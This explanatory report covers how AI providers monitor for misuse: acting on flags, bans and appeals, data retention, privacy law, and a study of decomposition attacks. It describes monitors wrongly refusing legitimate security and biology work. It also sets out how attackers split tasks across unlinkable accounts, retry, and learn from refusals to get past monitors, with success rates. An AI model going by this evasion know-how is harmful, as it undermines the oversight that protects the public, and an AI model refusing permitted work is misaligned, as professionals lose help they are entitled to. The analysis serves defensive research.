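Even a weak flag can justify a response if the response costs a harmless user little enough. Let p be the probability that the flag is right, H the harm that a response would prevent if it is, and C the cost to a harmless user if it isn't. The response is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

In the example, the monitor alone produces about 223 false flags for every true one, so acting on a flag is justified only if the harm prevented is at least 223 times the harm done to a harmless user. The added review lowers both figures to about 2.5. A short pause could meet the stricter 223-fold test if the danger is a serious intrusion, but closing a company's account usually would not. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same choice in *intrusion detection*. It points out that acting on every signal is costly and ignoring the signals makes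 the detector useless, and it proposes "waiting-time policies" to govern the response.

The table gives a reasonable way to match responses to evidence.

| Response | Cost to a harmless user | Evidence that could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse one answer | One lost answer | A strong flag on that answer, or a weaker one where the possible harm is severe |
| Slow the account down | Waiting | Several weak flags, or repeated attempts after refusals |
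| Ask for proof | Time, and personal or company details | Activity that fits both an attack and a legitimate job |
| Restrict tools or subjects | Some work becomes impossible | Repeated flags that a separate reviewer confirms |
| Suspend the account | All work through the account stops | A confirmed serious violation, or signs that someone has stolen the account |
| Report to the authorities | A possible investigation | A person has checked the original records and found an apparent serious crime or an imminent threat |

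Slowing an account limits how many approaches an attacker can try while the provider gathers evidence. This matters because persistence works, as it did against TurnGate. But slowing individual accounts has little effect on an attacker who divides the work among hundreds of them, unless the provider applies the limit to the linked accounts as a group.

Proof is useful only if somebody checks it, and nobody checked the false claims in the Cisco Talos logs. OpenAI may direct a flagged user to apply for a "trusted access" programme, which gives vetted customers more freedom. It can also restrict an account's access to advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities. For accounts it considers higher risk, OpenAI makes the model refuse most security requests that could serve either attack or defence, and gives its monitors more context to read.

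OpenAI says it may temporarily suspend an account that appears compromised, to protect the owner. For some violations, it sends a warning first and deactivates the account only if the user fails to correct the problem in time. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* lists legal requirements, severity and past violations among the factors in its decisions.

One account may also serve thousands of people. If a company builds an app on OpenAI's model, suspending the company's account cuts off every customer of the app. OpenAI therefore lets such companies attach a safety identifier to their traffic, so that it can act against one end user. A cluster of linked flags may also include an unrelated customer, like account C in the earlier example of five requests. Before suspending an account, the provider should therefore have evidence that ties that particular account to the attack, not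 just evidence that the cluster contains one.

Reporting a user to the police calls for the strongest evidence. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* describes how OpenAI handles a user who seems to be planning to hurt others. Its system flags the conversation for human review, and the reviewer can report the user to the police if the threat is imminent.

Reports of child sexual abuse material usually rest on firmer evidence than a model's judgement. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such material, in the first half of 2026. Hash matching, which compares a code computed from an uploaded file with the codes of known illegal images, produced 12,614 of them. A task split into harmless-looking questions has no comparable code to match, so a report about one would depend on somebody's interpretation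 of the linked conversations.

### Appeals

An appeal lets a user supply evidence that the monitor didn't have. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells users to log in with the banned account and complete a form. Users of its consumer plans who are banned for breaking its usage policy can still export their data. OpenAI accepts appeals by email or through its support service, and says it may tell users the details of its decision and the reasons for it. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, users can challenge certain decisions through a company's complaint process or take them to an outside dispute body.

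A user can contest a flag on their own message more easily than a flag on a cluster of conversations from several users. If the flag depended on what other users wrote, the provider can't show the user those conversations without exposing the people who wrote them. The user may be able to show only that their own request had an ordinary purpose, and an attacker would try to show the same thing.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. The table compares this with earlier figures from its *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). The figures for the second half of 2025 are Anthropic's own, as repeated by No AI Lockout, a campaign for better appeals.

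| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 33 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 51 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 36 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 35 |

Anthropic does not explain the eightfold rise in bans between the last two periods. Part of the rise may come from a wider count, because the 2025 page describes bans for breaking the usage policy, while the 2026 page also mentions breaches of the terms of service and supported-region rules. Many of the banned accounts may have nothing to do with dangerous requests.

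In the second half of 2025, Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans, or 3.3% of the number of appeals. In the first half of 2026 it overturned 42,000, or 10.6%. Neither percentage measures how often bans are wrong, because most banned users never appealed. The 42,000 reversals were 0.37% of the accounts banned in that period. If 10.6% of all those bans were wrong, there would have been about 1.2 million mistakes. The true number is probably lower, since people running thousands of fake accounts have less reason to appeal than innocent customers do. It could still be well above 42,000, because some innocent people don't appeal and reviewers may reject valid appeals.

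### Security researchers and biologists

False alarms fall most heavily on people who work on dangerous subjects. A security researcher who writes a program to prove a flaw is real produces much the same text as an attacker. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in such fields and acknowledges that its systems may flag valuable defensive work.

Approved access made a large difference in OpenAI's tests. With the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that demonstrates a flaw. With Daybreak Blue, the access level for approved defenders, it completed 92%. For red-teaming, or authorised practice attacks, the share rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Most of the failures under the standard safeguards were therefore due to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. Daybreak Blue still has limits, and Astra completed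 only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced requests with it.

In biology, stronger protection came with more refusals of harmless requests. SecureBio, which tested the safeguards for OpenAI, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. If a biologist asked 20 questions like the harmless ones in that test, and errors were independent, the chance of at least one refusal would be about 62%.

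These errors can add up to a case against the user. OpenAI says it may act on repeated attempts to find vulnerabilities at scale or to get restricted biological help, but a professional may have legitimate reasons to do either every day. An enforcement system that only counts flags would single out specialists as well as attackers.

Trusted access addresses this by checking people before they ask. Attackers should be rarer among verified staff of a vaccine laboratory than among strangers who ask the same questions, so a flag on the staff is more likely to be false. Someone may still steal a vetted account. OpenAI keeps monitoring approved users and still blocks the most dangerous help. Individual security researchers can apply for trusted access by verifying their identity, but the biology programme is for organisations, which leaves out biologists who work alone.

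### What providers publish

According to OpenAI's system card, accounts that reach a certain level of risk may go to a deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a person. The card doesn't report how many accounts reach either stage, how many people review them, or how often those people disagree with the automated verdict. It does report tests of the misuse monitor on borderline cases from real traffic, conversations from investigations and synthetic examples. These tests can show whether the monitor recognises difficult cases, but not what share of its flags on ordinary traffic are right, because ordinary traffic has a different mix of harmful and harmless conversations.

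Threat reports describe confirmed cases. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) covers an OpenAI report on banned accounts. OpenAI tied some to China's police, others to dating fraud, and others to political propaganda, such as an effort to discredit Japan's prime minister. A list of confirmed operations is evidence that review sometimes works, but it doesn't show how many innocent accounts the investigators also examined.

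Regular transparency pages have the opposite problem, with large totals and little detail. Anthropic doesn't break down its 11.4 million bans by reason, say how many followed human review, or give an error rate. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child-safety reports to NCMEC and 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, but gives no totals for bans, appeals or reversals.

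Both companies also report under the Digital Services Act, with the detailed counts in separate data files. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says OpenAI records warnings in the suspensions category and may count several actions against one piece of content, so the totals need careful reading. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the law.

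A provider could measure the share of correct flags fairly cheaply by having people check a random sample of them. In the example of a million conversations, a random 500 of the monitor's flags would include about two correct ones, enough to show that nearly all the flags were false. Measuring missed attacks is much harder. A random 10,000 of the conversations that the monitor let through would include only about two from an attack, and a person reading each conversation on its own might find nothing wrong with either.

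## Who holds the records, and privacy

A provider that wants to look for missed attacks may not have the conversations. An agent's work often passes through several companies, each of which records only its own part, and contracts and privacy law limit what they may keep.

### One task, five record keepers

Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company asks an AI assistant to summarise a customer's file and email the summary to a repair firm. A software company built the assistant using a Claude model that it rents through Amazon Bedrock, and an outside service sends the email.

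| Party | What it can usually observe | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider (Anthropic) | At most a safety alert | The conversation, which stays with Amazon |
| Cloud host (Amazon) | Everything the assistant sends to the model, and the answers | The employee's work in other software |
| Application company | The employee's account, the prompts and the tool calls | The insurer's internal systems |
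| Tool operator (the email service) | Sender, recipient and message | The request behind the message and the file it came from |
| Employer (the insurer) | The original file, logins and activity on its computers | The assistant's model calls, unless the software company shares them |

The first row depends on how the software company bought the model. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that the cloud host processes the data when customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. When customers buy directly from Anthropic, Anthropic processes the data and would take Amazon's place in that row. Outside tools divide the record further, and OpenAI warns its customers that the operator of an outside tool server applies its own retention rules to the data an agent sends there.

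If the claims handler pastes the summary into another company's chatbot to shorten it, then translates it with a model on their own laptop, Amazon's record ends before the paste. The second provider receives the paragraph without its history, and no provider has a record of the translation. The insurer might notice the paste if it monitors its computers. Similarly, when criminals switch to an uncensored model after a refusal, the first provider can't see what they do next.

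To reassemble the trace, the parties would have to pass along a common identifier and agree to compare logs. OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their findings in July, but only after the attack.

### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Under a zero-data-retention (ZDR) contract, the provider discards each prompt and answer once it has processed them. Banks and law firms want this because a provider that stores their clients' data is one more company they have to vet, disclose to clients and write into contracts.

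The table gives the periods in force in November 2026, from OpenAI's developer documentation and from Anthropic's pages for commercial and consumer customers.

| Service | Prompts and answers | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
| OpenAI API with ZDR | Not kept in those logs | Images that may show child sexual abuse; features that need storage |
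| Anthropic API, most models | Not kept by default | Up to 2 years if flagged; features that need storage |
| Anthropic API, most capable models | At least 30 days | Longer for safety investigations or legal duties; temporary ZDR for some customers |
| Claude consumer plans | Removed within 30 days after the user deletes a chat | Up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training |

Zero data retention (ZDR) has exceptions. Even under ZDR, Anthropic may keep the text of a flagged session for up to two years, and it keeps the results from its safety classifiers. OpenAI can withdraw ZDR for particular models and customers, after written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that its classifiers flag.

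These exceptions help little against split tasks. If the provider keeps only text flagged by a classifier that checks one exchange at a time, it discards the harmless-looking messages that a later review would need.

Anthropic gave this reason when it ended ZDR for its most capable models on 9 June 2026, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of variations of a prompt until one works, and espionage campaigns that become visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can read it in limited cases, such as after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter.

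The reasoning supports keeping data for some time, but not for any specific period. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic never argued for 30 days in particular. Customers objected to the 30-day rule, as Anthropic had predicted. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed the benchmark's private questions.

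### Monitoring with the customer's storage

Both companies now offer business customers a compromise. Anthropic opened Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) as a public beta on 23 November 2026. The text stays for the same 30 days in storage that the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's keys. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports that Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, occasionally scans the text for 15 minutes at a time. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case". According to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the case contains categories of harm, its status and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. Anthropic receives an alert without the text, while the customer investigates and reports back.

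OpenAI's equivalent is Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company receives only an alert's category and severity. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to share more.

This arrangement works well when someone has stolen a customer's access key. The thief's requests may look ordinary one at a time, but the customer can tell that none of its staff sent them. The arrangement works much less well when the customer is the attacker, because the attacker then receives the detailed alert. The provider can still suspend the account, but it has only a label to base that decision on.

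The customer may also have trouble checking an alert. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that EFS stores its safety records in a protected form that the customer's staff can't read directly. A transcript identifier is useful only if the customer keeps a readable copy elsewhere. On Anthropic's platform, EFS doesn't automatically cover data that other features store, such as uploaded files and sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts.

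Moving the storage also doesn't stop the provider's software from reading the text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* makes this objection, and noted in August that neither company had published an independent audit of its design. Technical checks could reduce how much customers have to trust the provider. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali proposes confidential computing, which processes data in a sealed part of a computer, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify what code is running there. He also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. A customer would have to verify the scanner again after each update.

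Eligible customers can use the Fable models with ZDR until EFS is ready for them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says real-time classifiers still apply to this traffic and that Anthropic may withdraw the option after misuse. For these customers, Anthropic has temporarily accepted the gap its June rule was meant to close.

### Short records, embeddings and scores

A 30-day log is still useful for linking steps. Suppose the five-step leak runs at one step every ten days. The agent reads the protected file on day 20 and sends the summary out on day 40, so the log still contains the read when the message goes out. At one step every 20 days, the read and the message are 40 days apart, and the provider has deleted the record of the read by the time the message goes out. The leak then takes 80 days, which is too long for some attackers but not all.

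A monitor can keep records for longer if it stores less about each request. The state machine that blocks outside messages after a protected read needs one bit per employee, which can be kept after the text is deleted. TwinGate compares embeddings, so its matching doesn't require stored prompts. A clustering monitor could likewise keep adding up old suspicion scores, but its reviewing model could no longer confirm or clear a flag without the text.

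Embeddings can also reveal the text they encode. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct text from its embedding. It recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly and could recover patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes. Longer passages are harder to reconstruct, but a company should still protect stored embeddings much as it protects the text.

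A classification score reveals less about what somebody wrote than the text does, but it can do more damage for its size. A high score for biological weapons beside a person's name is a serious accusation. Anthropic may keep the scores for flagged chats for up to seven years but keeps the text for at most two, so a score could remain for five years after the text needed to contest it has been deleted.

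### Legal duties to keep and to delete

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). The system's provider (Article 19) and the organisation using it (Article 26) must each keep those logs for at least six months, but only the logs under their control. An insurer that rents an assistant may control very little of its log.

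"High-risk" covers listed uses, such as screening job applicants or pricing life insurance, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. The claims assistant in the example would probably fall outside it, as would most chatbots and programming agents. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law that took effect on 27 July moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

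The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits how companies can keep and use these records. Article 5 requires them to collect personal data for specified purposes, use no more than those purposes need, and delete or anonymize it when they no longer need it. Preventing misuse can be a legitimate purpose, so the GDPR doesn't ban monitoring, but it makes it hard to justify keeping every conversation indefinitely in case one becomes useful, or reusing a security log to rank employees by productivity.

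The two laws conflict less than they appear to. The AI Act requires logs of events, which need not contain full conversations, and its six-month minimum does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. A company could keep a record of actions, policy decisions and identifiers for six months and delete the conversation text after 30 days. This would meet the logging duty but remove much of what a reviewing model reads.

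Employers face further limits. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had read an engineer's private messages on a work account and then dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, because its courts had not properly examined whether he knew in advance how far the monitoring would go or whether less intrusive methods were available. An employer can't avoid these requirements just by banning private use. A monitor that evaluates workers' behaviour may also be a high-risk system under the AI Act, which sets its own logging duties for such systems.

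These limits matter because an employer may hold more records than the model provider. For organisations that use Anthropic's Compliance API, transcripts from programs such as Claude Code on employees' machines are stored for six years by default, compared with the 30-day window for catching attackers.

Courts can also stop companies from deleting records. In The New York Times' copyright suit, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said zero data retention (ZDR) customers were unaffected because it had never stored their data.

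### Clio and patterns without names

In December 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, a system for studying how people use Claude without having staff read the conversations. It works in five steps.

1. A model extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out personal details.
2. The system computes embeddings of these descriptions and groups similar ones.
3. A model gives each group a title and summary, again without personal details.
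4. The system drops groups that represent too few accounts or conversations, since a description of three people may identify them.
5. Another model checks the remaining summaries for private information, and the system arranges those that pass into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

Anthropic tested Clio's privacy by having Claude grade its output at different stages for identifying information, and reported that very little survived to the end. This is encouraging, but it depends on a model detecting every detail that could identify someone, including details that look harmless separately but are identifying in combination. In a separate test on 19,476 synthetic chats, Clio reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy.

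*Urania* (2025), a system from Google researchers, replaces part of that judgement with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the published result. If D and D′ are collections that differ in a single record, M is the analysis and S is any set of possible results, then

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, adding one person's record can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. This protection requires added randomness, which obscures small groups. A rare attack involves only a small group, so the randomness tends to hide the pattern a security team is looking for.

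Clio can still help find misuse. Anthropic used it to discover a network of accounts writing spam for search engines, although no single conversation clearly broke its rules. But being in a cluster is weak evidence against a person. Suppose a cluster called "emails that imitate banks" contains 300 accounts, of which 60 belong to fraudsters and the rest to people who train staff to spot fraud. Banning the whole cluster would be wrong four times out of five. To separate the two groups, someone has to trace the cluster back to accounts and read the original conversations, which removes the privacy protection. Such a pattern can still justify an investigation or a better classifier.

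### Sharing signals between AI companies

When an attacker moves to another provider, a warning from the first could give the new one some of the history it lacks. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta, announced that all its member companies had signed an information-sharing agreement. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of advanced models. Sharing a new jailbreak technique, for example, helps other companies fix their safeguards and need not identify any user.

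Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud hosts and authorities after the distillation campaigns it reported in 2026. Indicators such as network addresses can help another provider find the same actor, though they go out of date when the actor changes proxy service.

Child-safety teams already exchange account-level signals through Lantern, a programme that the Tech Coalition, another industry group, launched in 2023. Participating technology companies can share email addresses, usernames and other clues about accounts that broke their rules. The coalition says that a signal is not proof, and each company is supposed to investigate for itself. AI companies would need the same rule. Otherwise, one provider's mistaken flag could lead all the others to close a person's accounts, and each ban might look like independent confirmation of the others.

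The new privacy arrangements also leave providers with less to share. A provider that receives only "cyber misuse, high severity" can tell its competitors that a customer had a serious cyber misuse incident, but not what the attacker asked for.

### The safety case and the surveillance objection

The argument for broad monitoring is that a provider can't connect the fragments of a split task if it deletes them immediately. Help Net Security cites an operation, described in Anthropic's September threat report, that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The customers whose data the provider scans also benefit when the scan reveals a stolen key. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, companies have long monitored their own staff for insider threats and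 now want help monitoring agents for them too.

Critics reply that attacks are so rare that nearly everyone in those records is innocent, and that having software read a conversation still counts as reading it. Providers can also change what counts as unsafe, and *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* said in August that neither company had disclosed its specific criteria. Any stored conversation can later be stolen or end up in court.

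Surveillance can also discourage lawful behaviour. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, which were legal to read, fell by about a fifth after the 2013 revelations about American government surveillance. The study can't rule out other causes, and a company's classifier differs from government surveillance. But people ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and crimes committed against them, and some would probably stop if they expected a stranger to read their questions.

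Monitoring is easiest to justify when a model could do serious damage, the search is limited to a few severe harms, and the records are deleted soon afterwards. Anthropic's June rule roughly fits, since it applies only to the most capable models. The privacy improvements that followed went to businesses with lawyers and bargaining power. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's scheme leaves out consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had ZDR, and Anthropic's ZDR contracts don't cover its consumer plans either. Someone who asks about a medical symptom on one of those plans has to trust the provider with the text.

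## Why intent can remain untraceable

Even a provider that keeps every customer's requests forever and can read them all at once may be unable to tell whether several harmless-looking requests belong to one harmful task, because its records don't show who will combine the answers. Combining answers from several sessions or accounts outside the provider's view is called answer pooling, and an attacker can do it in a paper notebook.

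In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) work out how far this limits any monitor. Two of them had helped build TwinGate, the system that links anonymous requests by learned intent, so they are partly criticising their own work.

### Two worlds with the same record

Suppose a forbidden program needs three pieces, and three accounts that the provider can't connect each ask for one. One person may have opened all three accounts to combine the answers, or three strangers who never meet may each want one piece for their own work. The wording, accounts, times and order of the requests are the same in both cases.

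No monitor that relies on this record can tell the two worlds apart, and the proof takes five steps.

1. Take any monitor. If it makes random choices, give it the same random numbers in both worlds.
2. When the first request arrives, the monitor has the same information in both worlds, so it makes the same decision.
3. Suppose all its decisions have matched so far. Its record, including those decisions, is then the same in both worlds, and so is the next request. Its next decision must match too.
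4. Repeating the third step shows that every decision matches to the end.
5. If the monitor allows all three requests, the attacker in the pooled world completes the program. If it blocks one, it also refuses a stranger in the separate world who did nothing wrong.

More analysis of the same record doesn't help. The provider could compute embeddings, suspicion scores or summaries, search old requests, examine the model's internal activity, or retrain the monitor on past traffic. Each would give the same result in both worlds because each starts from the same record. Reading the model's proposed answer, as TurnGate does, can show how useful that answer would be, but not who will combine it with other answers. Sun and colleagues rely on the data-processing inequality, which Azarafrooz applied to prompts and logs. The theorem fits better here than in Azarafrooz's case because these signals depend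 only on the record.

The proof shows that such a pair of worlds can exist, but not that every attack leaves a record this uninformative. If only one person a year asks for piece A, and requests for B and C arrive an hour later, the coincidence is evidence of an attack. But when a thousand harmless people ask for each piece every week, an attacker adds only one more request for each, and about a billion combinations of three requests could be the attack.

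### The cost in refused requests

The difficulty of tracing intent therefore depends on how many harmless people want the same capabilities as the attacker. To measure it, Sun and colleagues imagine an ideal monitor that can identify exactly which capability each request would supply. For each capability, the monitor sees the attacker's request along with harmless requests for the same capability, and each request is equally likely to be the attacker's.

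Suppose harmless users make 20 requests for A, 8 for B and 40 for C. The monitor has to stop only one piece, and blocking B refuses the fewest harmless requests. To be certain of stopping the attack, it must refuse all nine requests for B, eight of them harmless. If it does this in a quarter of campaigns, chosen at random, it stops a quarter of the attacks and refuses an average of two harmless requests per campaign. No policy can stop as many attacks with fewer harmless refusals, because the monitor can't refuse the attacker's request more often than it refuses the harmless requests that look the same.

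For an attacker who makes one attempt at each piece, the best achievable result is

ASR = max(0, 1 − B/D)

ASR is the attack success rate on the protected task the monitor guards least well. B is the average number of harmless requests the monitor refuses during a campaign. D is the number of harmless requests it would have to refuse to stop every task for certain. D equals the number of harmless requests for the piece of each task that harmless users request least, added up across all tasks.

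In the researchers' test collection, D is 17.5% (1,998 of 11,393 harmless requests). A monitor that may refuse only 1% of the harmless requests, about 114, can't lower the attack success rate below 94%.

That assumes harmless users and attackers all arrive through new accounts. If harmless users return through accounts the provider recognises, the provider can block new accounts that ask for certain pieces and still answer returning users. In the most favourable arrangement that Sun and colleagues tried, this stopped every one-attempt attack but also blocked about 0.8% of harmless requests.

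#### When people try again

A second formula covers an attacker who may try each piece up to R times:

ASR = max(0, 1 − b / (d(R − (R − 1)b)))

Here b is the share of harmless requests for these capabilities that the monitor refuses, counting retries, and d is the share it would have to refuse to stop every task if nobody retried. The table uses b = 1% and the researchers' example value of d = 0.0506, which lies between the two extremes above and matches the median of 800 simulated ways of grouping harmless users.

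| Attempts per piece (R) | d(R − (R − 1)b) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0506 | 80.2% |
| 2 | 0.1007 | 90.1% |
| 16 | 0.8020 | 98.75% |

Much of this rise comes from how the formula counts refusals. Harmless users also retry after a refusal, so fully blocking one of them counts as R refusals instead of one. With sixteen attempts, a 1% limit on refused requests lets the monitor fully block only about one in 1,600 harmless users' tasks.

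Sun and colleagues also give a version that counts each fully blocked task once. If f is the share of harmless tasks that the monitor blocks at every attempt, then ASR = max(0, 1 − f/d), which does not depend on R. With f at 1%, the attack succeeds 80% of the time, however often anyone retries. This version is less pessimistic, and a provider that cares mainly about people who never get an answer should use it. But it assumes that the monitor recognises every rewording of the same request, which real monitors can't do.

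### Testing ten policies

To test real monitors, the researchers wrote 500 synthetic programming tasks with an unauthorised purpose and ran them only on isolated machines. They used nine to develop the procedure, and each of the other 491 had to pass three tests. First, two commercial models had to refuse the whole task. Second, the attacker's own model, modified to no longer refuse requests, had to be unable to complete the task alone. Third, a protected service had to answer each piece of the task separately, and the combined answers had to work.

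Only 262 tasks passed. Most of the others failed because some pieces didn't work or didn't fit together. The final collection contains the 91 tasks that had at least ten harmless requests for every piece, with 365 pieces and 11,393 harmless requests in total. Language models wrote the harmless requests, and the researchers kept a request only if its answer passed the same software test as the attacker's piece. To stop a monitor from succeeding just by recognising certain wording, they assigned the same request to the attacker in some runs and to a harmless user in others.

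A policy could refuse at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of ordinary, unrelated ones. One of the ten policies used no monitor, and another received an exact list of the capability each request would supply. The table gives results for 23 tasks of kinds not used to tune the monitors, with nearly twelve harmless requests for each attack request.

| Policy | Attacks that succeed, one attempt | Attacks that succeed, two attempts | Harmless requests for the same capability refused |
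|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Classifier based on word patterns | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, an off-the-shelf guard model | 99.4% | 100% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate, adapted | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering monitor, adapted | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Judge with a running summary | 37.9% | 52.1% | 16.3% |
| Judge with descriptions of forbidden tasks | 94.0% | 100% | 1.3% |
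| Judge with a list of capabilities supplied so far | 100% | 100% | 0.01% |
| Matching requests to known pieces | 72.9% | 91.6% | 5.5% |
| Exact capabilities, separate record for each account group | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Every policy that met both limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed at the first attempt and all of them at the second. Poor tuning explains only part of this. In a separate one-attempt test, Sun and colleagues chose the best threshold for each monitor using the test tasks themselves. Among monitors that refused at most 1% of the harmless requests, the best still let 96.3% of attacks succeed. No monitor stopped every attack without refusing at least 65% of the harmless requests.

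The policy with exact knowledge is the most informative because it made no mistakes in reading requests. When it kept a separate record for each group of linked accounts, an attacker with new accounts always succeeded. Keeping one record for all users stopped every attack, but the policy then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. It failed in both cases because it lacked information about which requests belonged together.

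The 100% figures apply only to tasks that the researchers had already shown could be split successfully. Of the 491 tasks they screened, 47% failed at that stage, when no monitor was in use.

### What a refusal tells each side

The provider can't hide from an attacker whether a request got through, because the attacker sees either an answer or a refusal. These responses are enough for the attacker to learn which kinds of request the monitor tends to allow.

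If the attacker's best version of a request gets through with probability r, and the task has n equally difficult pieces, the chance of obtaining them all within R independent attempts each is

V = [1 − (1 − r)^R]^n

With three pieces and r = 0.5, the attacker succeeds 12.5% of the time with one attempt per piece and 91% of the time with five.

Sun and colleagues compared a simulated attacker that never changed its approach with one that learned only from whether its own attempts were allowed or blocked. Across 3,072 simulated settings, the unchanging attacker typically succeeded 47.2% of the time and the learning attacker 99.4%. Perfect knowledge of what the monitor would allow raised the success rate only to 99.8%.

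The provider learns much less from refusals than the attacker does. Suppose it refuses 100 requests, one from an attacker and 99 from harmless programmers. The refusals don't show which request came from the attacker, and neither do retries, since some of the programmers will also reword their requests and try again. A monitor retrained on its own decisions would only learn to repeat them. Appeals could supply the missing evidence, but few users would appeal a single refusal.

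The formula for V assumes that failed attempts don't change the monitor's state. Real monitors can keep a record of those attempts, as TwinGate and the clustering monitor did. An attacker who fails repeatedly may therefore find each attempt harder than the last, at least if the new requests resemble the old ones.

### Why the clustering results looked better

The clustering monitor did much better in its original tests, where it caught about two-thirds of distributed attacks. This is probably mainly because Brown and colleagues drew their harmless traffic from general programming and web tasks. Few of those harmless users wanted what the attacker wanted, so a cluster of requests about breaking into a machine was good evidence of an attack. In the test by Sun and colleagues, harmless users asked for exactly the same pieces as the attacker.

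Their results support this explanation. When there was one harmless request for each attack request, instead of nearly twelve, the judge with a running summary stayed within both limits and cut the attack success rate to 39.8% on the first attempt. The rate rose to 84.2% when the attacker had five attempts.

The two studies also measure wrongful refusals differently. Let s be the share of harmless requests that ask for one of the sensitive capabilities, m the share of those that the monitor refuses, and g the share of all other harmless requests it refuses. Then the overall share refused is

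s × m + (1 − s) × g

In one simulation by Sun and colleagues, s was 0.061%, so about 610 of every million harmless requests asked for a sensitive capability. The policy with exact knowledge and a single record for everyone refused 25.5% of these, or about 155, and none of the other harmless requests. A provider that looked only at the total would consider this monitor excellent, even though people who write security tools for a living might find the service unusable.

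The tested monitors were also adaptations. Sun and colleagues' version of the clustering monitor used a much smaller model than the original's GPT-4.1-mini, and it read only users' requests rather than agents' actions. The threshold they chose for it blocked nothing. Their version of TwinGate initially read only about 4% of a typical request. After they repaired it, it still had no useful threshold because nearly all its similarity scores were close to the maximum.

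Another problem was that four of the monitors, including the clustering one, read only the first 400 characters of each request. In 2,488 of the 2,491 harmless requests in the main test set, those characters held only background text. When the researchers removed the background and scored the requests again, these monitors separated the original attack requests from the harmless ones about as well as chance, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.54. This agrees with the proof, but the zeros in the table are still weak evidence against the original systems. The policy with exact knowledge is stronger evidence because it didn't depend on reading the text.

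Brown and colleagues write that their monitor helps but "does not solve" distributed misuse, and that it needs related evidence to recur across sessions.

### How realistic the assumptions are

Nobody outside the providers knows how often harmless users ask for the pieces of an attack, or how their accounts are grouped. Public collections of conversations don't reveal who later combined the answers. Sun and colleagues therefore had to choose the groupings themselves, and the trade-off between protection and refusals varied greatly with the choice. At a 1% refusal limit, the attack success rate for a monitor that blocks newcomers ranged from about 36% to 91% across the middle 90% of their 800 groupings.

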